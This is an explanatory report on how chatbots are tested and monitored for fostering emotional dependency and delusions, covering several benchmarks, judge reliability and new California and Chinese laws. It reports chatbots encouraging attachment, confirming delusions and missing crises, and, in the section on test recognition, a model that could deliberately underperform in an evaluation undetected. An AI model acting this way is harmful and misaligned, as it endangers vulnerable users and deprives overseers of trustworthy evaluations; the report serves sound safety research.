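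*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) created 30 kinds of simulated user by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as mania and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. *Lost in Delusion* based 30 characters on 40 publicly reported cases and ran each one with and without a delusional belief.

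*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) rates 19 aspects of emotional support, including whether a chatbot fosters dependency. One simulated user insists she is fine and only a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days and has given away her cat. The chatbot has to respond to what she has disclosed even though she denies that anything is wrong.

| Test | Source of user messages | Length | Grader | Main finding |
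|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DelusionEval* | Chats of 18 people | Up to 20 messages, more in some runs | GPT-5.1 | Every model showed some of the harmful behaviours |
| Singh and colleagues | 4 simulated characters, 800 conversations | Up to 12 exchanges | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 | Models differed widely in how far they encouraged attachment |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 simulated users, 810 conversations | Up to 10 exchanges | Judge model, checked by a psychiatrist | Risk grew during conversations and depended on the user |
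| *Lost in Delusion* | 30 simulated characters, 4,200 conversations | 16 exchanges | Qwen3 30B, checked by five people | Some models saw distress but failed to act on it |
| Chacón Sartori | Simulated users, 57 conversations in the main comparison | Set for each run | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Similar overall scores hid different weaknesses |

Some of the researchers have ties to the industry. OpenAI and Google supported the work on *DelusionEval*, one of Weilnhammer's co-authors works at Microsoft AI, and Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which has developed its own emotional-support system.

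### Differences between chatbots

Singh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average score of 0.14 for encouraging attachment, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5, 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available. Models from the same company tended to score similarly, whatever their size. The researchers conclude that the differences probably come from post-training, so companies should be able to reduce the problem.

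Weilnhammer and colleagues also found the least concerning behaviour in a Claude model and the most in a Grok model. In *DelusionEval*, Grok 4.20 showed relational behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings, in 53.4 per cent of the replies scored for them, compared with 11.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test, because different groups using different methods found the same company's models among the worst.

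The rankings agree less elsewhere. In *DelusionEval*, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviours in 27.0 per cent of its replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer can't assume that a newer or larger model will be safer in these conversations.

### Replies that suit one user and harm another

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how a chatbot's ordinary kindness can make some users' problems worse. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether something he touched was contaminated, and the chatbot reassures him. He feels better briefly, so he learns to ask again whenever he is anxious. The same reassurance would do most people no harm.

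Insecure attachment can produce a similar loop. A user asks whether the chatbot really cares about her, it answers with strong affection, and she comes to rely on that reassurance. The researchers scored every exchange, so they could distinguish conversations where the risk kept rising from those where the chatbot recovered. They also found trade-offs between kinds of harm, so a company that corrects one of its chatbot's habits may make another worse.

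*Lost in Delusion* examines why some models fail to help a deluded user in danger. The researchers asked each model to rate the user's distress before it replied. In the last four exchanges, when the user talked about self-harm or harming others, the models rated the distress as moderate at least 88 per cent of the time, whether or not the user was deluded. Yet one small model, OLMo 3 7B, directed users towards help at some point during those exchanges in 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion and only 22 per cent with one.

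The model could recognise the distress when asked but didn't act on it, so a developer who tested only for recognition would have found almost nothing wrong.

Having the model assess the user's distress before every reply reduced harmful replies when the user had no delusion, but not when the user was delusional. Having the model check for delusions and then write itself advice on how to respond worked better, but OLMo missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages. Without either step, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 per cent of replies. However, Haiku was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, which may matter if it makes a frightened person stop listening.

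Specialised mental-health chatbots can fail in similar ways. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source ones. They offered suitable crisis resources 85 to 92 per cent of the time when messages mentioned suicide directly, but all three sometimes missed the danger when simulated patients revealed the same thoughts indirectly over several messages. The most common failure in longer conversations was to keep telling a patient that her feelings were valid while she became more hopeless.

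Chandra and colleagues found 67 different paths to failure, but this isn't a failure rate, because their program searched for bad outcomes. It chose the patient's next move from six options, such as expressing more distress or revealing a crisis. Random choices found only 29 paths. The patient became more hopeless partly because the program steered her that way, so the transcripts don't show how much the chatbot contributed to her hopelessness.

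### Do simulated users behave like people?

Singh and colleagues instructed their simulated users to keep escalating when the chatbot objected. The model playing each user had to revise any message in which the user seemed to back off, and the user could not have moments of insight. Even if a chatbot said exactly what a lonely student needed to hear, the simulated student would keep escalating. The test can therefore measure whether a chatbot resists the user, but not whether it helps them.

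The researchers defend this design on the grounds that documented cases of harm involve sustained escalation. They made the users' behaviour extreme so that even someone who sees value in AI companionship would agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage that behaviour. This is a good argument for using the test to check boundaries, but it doesn't show that ordinary people become attached in the way the simulated users do.

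CoMPASS also leaves out harm that the chatbot initiates, such as when a companion app makes the first romantic advance. This is a serious omission for a test of attachment, because relationship-seeking models increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

*Lost in Delusion* had two raters with clinical psychology training read a sample of its simulated users' messages and judge how distressed the user was and whether he was delusional. Their ratings matched the intended level of distress well (a weighted kappa of 0.81) and the intended presence of delusion moderately (0.57). The messages therefore mostly expressed what the researchers wanted, but real people in the same state might write quite differently. The paper acknowledges that the messages are more stylised than real chats.

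Chacón Sartori makes the related point that conversations in his own test may be difficult without being realistic. The model playing the user could write demanding messages that all sound alike and are unlike those of real people asking for help. He has not yet had people rate how realistic the messages are.

Weilnhammer and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research in which language models could partly predict people's survey answers and behaviour when given rich information about them. But their own simulated users were based on much less information, a short description of a vulnerability and an aim. The researchers accept that no simulation can capture all of human behaviour, but argue that theirs still reveals a level of risk that companies shouldn't ignore.

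Human trials could provide a better check on simulated users. Researchers could have simulated users talk to the five versions of the model from Kirk and colleagues' trial and see whether the simulated users' attachment changed as the human participants' did. If it didn't, a developer would have little reason to trust those simulated users' reactions to a new model.

### Can a replayed user react to a better answer?

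Real transcripts avoid the problem of artificial users, but the users in them can't respond to the new model. In *DelusionEval*, the judge grades the new model's reply, the researchers discard it, and the next test point returns to the original transcript. A new model might tell a user plainly that it is a computer program, but in the next message he still thanks the chatbot for waking up, because that is what he wrote to GPT-4o.

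The test therefore measures how well a model handles a series of conversations that have already gone wrong. It can't show whether a better answer near the start would have changed the user's mind, so a careful model may score lower than it should. A careless model could also score too high, because its own bad replies never accumulate.

The researchers acknowledge that a model might never reach such a conversation if it had been responding from the beginning, but they reply that any safe chatbot has to handle these chats because real people had them. Their argument is strongest when a company replaces the model behind an existing product, because the new model has to continue conversations the old one started, including the bad ones.

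Replaying a conversation can also make models seem to have improved when they haven't. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviours in 86.2 per cent of their scored replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the rate was 50.3 per cent. They had chosen excerpts that contained harmful behaviour, so they expected a lower rate on a second run.

GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6 per cent, about 71 percentage points lower than in the original transcripts, but running GPT-4o again produces about half of that improvement. The remaining 35 points are better evidence of progress between the two models.

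GPT-4o's rate in the rerun may also have been lower because the researchers tested models without ChatGPT's memory or original system prompt. Since memory can make a chatbot more agreeable, *DelusionEval* may understate the danger for people who use the full product. Leaving out a careful system prompt could instead make the test overstate it. Chacón Sartori designed EMPATH to test complete products, but he has so far published results only for models without a product's added instructions and filters.

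### Judges that agree and still disagree

Singh and colleagues tested their judges more rigorously than most researchers do. Across all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which many researchers would consider good enough. But when the team used each judge to test whether a particular kind of pressure made a particular model worse, the results differed in 10 of 24 comparisons. In seven of those, the score went up with one judge and down with the other.

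The cause was a difference in how the judges used the low end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52.4 per cent of replies a 0, whereas GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9 per cent a 0 and usually gave a 1. If a chatbot answers a homework question normally, and later tells an affectionate user kindly but firmly that it isn't his girlfriend, one judge might score the two replies 0 and 0.2, and the other 1 and 0.8. The first judge's scores would suggest that affection made the chatbot slightly worse, and the second's that it made the chatbot better.

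The high correlation also came mostly from the large differences between models. When the researchers compared conversations with the same model, the average correlation was only 0.47. Ranking two mostly sensible conversations is harder than recognizing that a chatbot that declares its devotion is worse than one that declines to. A developer checking whether an update has made its model slightly worse usually faces the harder task.

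The two judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, but the worst model's score was 7.1 times the best model's with one judge and 2.4 times with the other. Singh and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking and not on the size of the gaps.

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Chacón Sartori first had his judge rate each aspect of a conversation from 1 to 10. He then gave the same judge five pass-or-fail questions for each aspect, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one question about the user's safety. The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the highest-scoring model.

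He also compared an earlier judge with two psychologists, who read pairs of conversations and chose the better one. The judge agreed with one psychologist 76 per cent of the time and with the other 60 per cent. The psychologists agreed with each other only 47 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Chacón Sartori argues that a judge should agree with experts at least as often as they agree with one another. His judge did, but agreement near chance is a low standard, and each comparison rested on only 15 to 21 pairs.

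Weilnhammer and colleagues report much better results. Their judge almost perfectly separated conversations they had prepared as clearly risky or clearly safe, which shows that it can recognise extreme cases. A conversation in which a user becomes slightly more dependent would probably fall between these extremes.

In *Lost in Delusion*, the judge agreed well with people about whether a reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user toward help, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.82. It agreed less well with them on four aspects of empathy, including whether the reply dismissed the user's feelings, with alpha between 0.31 and 0.55. The people also agreed much less with one another about empathy.

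That judge also graded each reply with at most three earlier exchanges as context, so it could miss harm that built up over the full 16.

### One conversation is not enough

A model can also give very different answers to the same simulated user. Chacón Sartori repeated his tests five times with identical instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three models overall, but its score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. A developer who ran that test only once could have concluded that the model was either excellent or dangerous.

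Repeating a test can also show that a model does better than its first score suggested. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the first comparison, its lowest among the results on suicide or immediate danger that Chacón Sartori highlighted, but it averaged 9.4 over the five later runs. He argues that developers should report this variation as a safety property. A suicidal user gets only one of the possible replies, which could be a bad one even if the average is good.

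### Are 12 exchanges long enough?

Conversations in CoMPASS were limited to 12 exchanges and averaged about nine. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT contained more than a million words. Singh and colleagues set the limit for practical and financial reasons and expect worse behaviour in longer tests.

One test conversation ran for 36 exchanges, and the simulated user's attachment grew more slowly than in the 12-exchange tests. By the end, Grok was calling the user "my beloved" and supporting the user's decision to live entirely for the chatbot. A 12-exchange test may therefore stop before the worst replies appear, though one conversation can't show how often such replies occur.

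*DelusionEval* provides stronger evidence. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0 per cent of replies failed to discourage self-harm with the standard excerpts, and 41.1 per cent did when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Part of the increase could be imitation, since the added messages may contain more of the same behaviour. After allowing for that, the researchers still found that every 100 additional messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and relational ones by about 6.

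*Lost in Delusion* found that how quickly the user's distress grew made no noticeable difference. But every conversation had 16 exchanges, so even the slowest decline could fit into one evening. The result doesn't show what happens when someone gets worse over several months.

Cost is a real obstacle to longer tests. Because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again with each new message, the total amount of text over n exchanges of equal length is proportional to

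1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

If a model processes the whole conversation for each reply, and each exchange counts as one unit of text, it processes 78 units over 12 exchanges and 45,150 over 300. The conversation is 25 times as long, but the model processes almost 580 times as much text. Software can save some of this work by storing earlier calculations. A judge that reads the whole conversation before grading each reply adds a similar amount of processing.

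Privacy limits the use of real conversations. *DelusionEval* releases its short excerpts under a data use agreement, with names and other personal details removed by hand. It doesn't release the longer histories, which revealed the effect of length, because personal details couldn't be reliably removed from them in the same way.

### Training towards the test

Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that fixed sets of questions become less useful as companies adjust their models to score well on them. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a company that publishes a poor score has good reason to train its next model on similar conversations.

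Singh and colleagues have released their instructions and all 800 transcripts so that anyone can check the results. Developers could also train models on them. *Lost in Delusion* suggests that developers use its conversations to train models for the situations where open models fail most. Users would probably benefit if this worked, but a model's score on those conversations would no longer show how it handles unfamiliar ones.

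Weilnhammer and colleagues generate new conversations for every test, so a developer can't train a model to repeat the right replies, although it can still train on the same 30 kinds of user. It would be more convincing to keep some vulnerabilities secret until the test, much as OpenAI kept some attackers out of Astra's training when it tested resistance to jailbreaks.

### When a model recognises the test

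A chatbot may be more careful in a conversation that looks like a test than it would be with a real user. OpenAI found in its deployment simulations that replayed conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, and *DelusionEval* should share some of that advantage because its users are real. However, its anonymisation process replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles. A message in which someone complains about her boyfriend, Dr Martin Caldwell, might look like a test to a model.

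Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the chatbots' replies that any of them suspected the user was simulated. This is only weak reassurance, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without mentioning it in its reply.

The Astra card shows why this is hard to rule out. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI can measure this only when the model writes that reasoning down, and it found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation undetected.

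Those experiments were not about lonely or deluded users, and OpenAI found that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. But six days after publishing the card, the company added a warning to its alignment results, which concern whether a model acts as its developers intend. It said that not observing failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the evidence that the model recognises when it is being tested.

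Researchers could measure whether a model responds differently to emotional dependency when a conversation looks like a test. They could give it the same conversation twice, once with small signs of a test, such as an implausible name, and once without. If the model urged the user to call a friend only when the signs were there, its good score would be a poor guide to how it treats people at home.

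## Can monitoring after release make up for what tests miss?

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can check actual conversations to see how it behaves with people. Companies have found and corrected serious faults this way within days. But the model may harm people before anyone notices, and it may harm some of them in ways that their conversations don't reveal.

### Learning from use or proving safety first

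After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that no set of tests can predict every problem and that real use reveals the subtler ones. Morrin and colleagues recount a similar experience at Microsoft in 2023. After releasing its Bing chatbot, the company found that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it temporarily limited their length.

Delay can also harm users. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced bad replies about emotional reliance by roughly 80 per cent in real use. If OpenAI had first run a year of trials, people would have spent that year talking to the worse model. This is a strong argument for releasing improvements quickly, though a company can't be sure an update is an improvement until it has measured the effects.

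The opposing view is that this approach makes users the test subjects. Unlike participants in a research trial, someone who opens an app after an update has not agreed to take part in a test. Researchers running a trial can also exclude people at high risk and stop the trial if it goes badly. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, said in September 2026 that companion chatbots were "unleashed on our kids with vastly inadequate protections", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

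In 2025, California's lawmakers passed a bill to require proof before release. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless the companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports.

That bill was about what a chatbot writes. Dependency is a change in a person, so applying the same principle to it would require trials with people. The case for such trials is strongest for products designed to create attachment. Kirk and colleagues showed in only four weeks that a relationship-seeking model made people more attached to it, and the maker of a companion app could run a similar trial before launch.

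A company can't prove that a chatbot will never cause harm. Even after 1,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. A more practical rule would require a trial of a fixed length and specify in advance which results would stop the release.

### How companies monitor conversations

The least intrusive method is to run a classifier on a random sample of conversations and keep only the totals. Nobody has to read the messages, and the developer can see whether an update has made a particular kind of bad reply more common. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it continues to monitor its safety categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards as needed. But totals don't show which conversations are going wrong, so the developer can't use them alone to help the people in those conversations.

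To help that person, the company has to check conversations as they happen and connect the result to an account. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. When it detects that a user is planning to harm someone else, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat, but was not reporting self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

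Some warning signs become clear only across several chats. For example, a woman might write one evening that she no longer sees the point of anything, then start a new chat a week later and ask about the dose of her sleeping tablets. The second message looks routine on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate model writes a short, factual note, called a safety summary, about the earlier warning sign. ChatGPT can then use the note to answer more cautiously when she asks about her tablets.

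OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. Astra's "safety context" appears to work on the same principle.

The safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has said it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but didn't mention dependency. Detecting dependency would probably require much more information, such as whether a user mentions friends less often than six months ago. A company that deletes its notes sooner protects the user's privacy better but is less likely to notice such a change.

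### Do these safeguards work?

OpenAI tested the safety summaries and related training on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. The table shows how much safe-response performance improved. The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

| Subject | One long conversation | Several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
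| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent of replies, or from 60 to 90 per cent.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The company ran all of these tests itself. They suggest that ChatGPT makes good use of the notes, but they can't measure how many people the notes have protected.

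When OpenAI announced break reminders in October 2025, it also published figures on the quality of the model's replies. Those figures don't show whether the reminders get users to stop, which has to be measured separately. Warnings alone may do little. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes research suggesting that flattery can draw even a rational user who has been warned into a delusional spiral. Some people also continue to perceive a chatbot as human after learning that it is a machine. A limit on session length, like the one Microsoft imposed on Bing, doesn't depend on persuading the user.

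There is less evidence on detecting dependency. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested whether a language model could recognise a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment to a character, as a conversation unfolded. They had Claude write 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. In ten the user formed such an attachment, in another ten the chatbot flattered the user but the user didn't become attached, and the remaining ten had neither attachment nor flattery.

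After each message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the whole conversation so far and gave five separate verdicts. The table shows how many dialogues the system would have blocked under three different rules.

| Verdicts needed to block | Attached user | Flattering chatbot | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

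Rath and colleagues preferred to require all five verdicts. They reasoned that a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation, whereas a missed sign only delays detection until the next message.

When all five were required, the system raised no false alarms in twenty harmless dialogues and found all ten attached users. But the sample was so small that, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, these results can't rule out a false alarm rate of almost 14 per cent or a miss rate of about a quarter.

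The dialogues may also have made attachment too easy to detect. The system detected it after an average of 2.2 messages, and in one case after the user's opening message, which included "You're the only source I trust now." Real dependency often develops over weeks, and its early signs may be much less obvious. Claude also wrote the dialogues that it later judged. Rath and colleagues acknowledge relying on synthetic conversations and a single family of judge models, and call for trials with real users.

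When Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers on a real conversation, Allan Brooks's, they repeatedly flagged it. Together, these results suggest that a monitor can recognise blatant cases, but they are little evidence that it could find someone who is slowly becoming dependent.

### The costs of monitoring

Because signs of attachment are rare, even a detector that is 99 per cent accurate could raise about 34 false alarms for every correct one. The harm from a false alarm depends on the company's response. A brief reminder to take a break does a user little harm, but a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue may leave someone alone at a bad moment.

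Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot that ends a worrying conversation to a psychotherapist who walks out when a session gets difficult. In psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. The researchers accept that these comparisons don't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, but they want companies to test how a chatbot should end such conversations rather than assume that stopping is safe.

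Monitoring also requires a lot of computing. Rath and colleagues' method uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot because it checks every message five times. Smaller judge models, or fewer checks on low-risk conversations, might reduce the computing needed. OpenAI already uses a significant amount of computing to monitor Astra for misaligned actions whenever outside users have it use tools, so a company can monitor live use on a large scale if it considers the danger serious enough.

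Privacy is harder to protect when a company wants to learn about users' lives. Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, including hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers would collect as little information as possible, remove names and work in secure systems. This could show whether a worrying kind of conversation often precedes illness. But many people would reasonably refuse to share such records, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

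### What the law requires

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company must also publish a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

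The law requires no testing before release and doesn't mention dependency. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, but neither measure is in the enacted law.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret because, by OpenAI's count, Adam Raine's conversations alone could have added more than 100 referrals.

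California's newer law, Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, is much stricter but protects only children, unless a company chooses to apply the protections to everyone instead of checking users' ages. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company that admits children to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds.

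Adam's Law requires the company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging breaks. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day.

The chatbot's memory of past conversations must also be off by default, with an exception for users aged 16 or over if the company has effective controls to keep the chatbot's safeguards from weakening. The law mentions limits on multi-turn conversations as one such control, so its drafters evidently had the harms of long conversations in mind. The definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, which may allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

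But the risk assessment has no minimum length and doesn't have to include a trial with children. A company could rely on simulated conversations of 12 exchanges, though it would have to describe its methods and explain why if it used only public benchmarks. The law does require tests with children and parents every two years, starting by January 2028, but these measure whether people can find and use the safety features.

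A company must repeat the assessment when an update materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. OpenAI expected the changes in its April 2025 update to be subtle. A company that made the same mistake might decide it didn't need a new assessment.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties don't start until July. Adam's Law also deletes the older law's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. That deletion appears to take effect in January, so for six months companies would not have to provide the old reminders or most of the new protections.

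Chatbots already in use must have their first independent compliance audit by January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so a small companion app could operate for years without one. A separate law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

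OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law on the day Newsom signed it, but other businesses had objected to the bill. *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks ahead. The version it criticised covered psychological or emotional harm to a child that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable", whereas the enacted law requires such harm to be both. This gives companies a clearer idea of what to look for, but the harm to a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends may not meet the standard.

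China's rules cover adults too. Five agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Just Security reports that they apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style, and sustain an emotional interaction with the public. They exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. This distinction may be hard to apply to a general chatbot, because people use the same product for both questions and company.

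The Chinese rules call for companies to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social interaction, according to Help Net Security. Companies must also give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes more specific duties proposed in the December 2025 draft, including an alert after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment when a company launched or materially changed a humanlike feature.

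In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry may reveal more than the companies have published, but it doesn't impose a continuing duty to test, monitor or report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but these duties don't mention emotional dependency. The Act's rules on emotions cover systems that recognise them from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, and ban such systems in workplaces and schools with some exceptions. These rules don't apply to a chatbot that only reads what a user types.

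### Which methods could find a slow harm?

Companies and regulators have several ways to learn about harms that ordinary tests miss. These methods differ in what they can detect and in how many people use the model before the results arrive.

| Method | What it could detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with people | Common effects on attachment and wellbeing | Before release, after weeks or months |
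| Staged release | Bad replies, and rarer harms if the company follows up with users | Days for replies, months for changes in people's lives |
| Independent access to usage data | Changes in replies and habits that the company may have overlooked | Days or weeks after release |
| Incident reporting | Severe harm that someone connects with the chatbot | Usually after the harm |

Suppose that 1 per cent of people lose touch with their friends over any three months, and a new model raises this to 1.1 per cent. Among 800 million users, the model would cause 800,000 more people to lose touch with their friends. In a trial with 1,000 people on each model, the expected result would be 10 cases with the old model and 11 with the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

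For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives about 163,000 people per group. Few researchers could recruit that many for a trial, but a large company could easily include them in a staged release, in which it gives the new model to more people step by step. About 163 people in the first stage would lose touch with their friends because of the model, compared with 800,000 if the company released it to everyone at once.

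This would work only if the company asked people about their friends and waited three months for the answers. But OpenAI released a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks in the model's first year, so the next update could be ready before the company knew how the last one had affected users.

A trial of a few thousand people is better suited to detecting common effects, such as the increase in attachment that Kirk and colleagues found, than rare ones. A company that wants to release a relationship-seeking model could therefore learn a good deal from a month-long trial first, but it would still need a staged release to look for rarer harms.

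Independent access to usage data could reveal problems that a company has little reason to look for, such as growing use late at night. Morrin and colleagues also want supervised experiments that compare different levels of flattery or different ways of ending a conversation. Unlike usage data, an experiment lets researchers assign the chatbot's behaviour at random and find out whether it caused a change.

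A single detailed incident report can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, without any statistical model. But incident reports don't show how many people used the chatbot without harm, and someone who is becoming dependent may not realise there is anything to report. Adam's Law requires companies to let outsiders report risks to children, and the state's Attorney General must set up a public complaints system by 2028. These channels will help only if companies respond to reports better than OpenAI's support team first responded to Allan Brooks.
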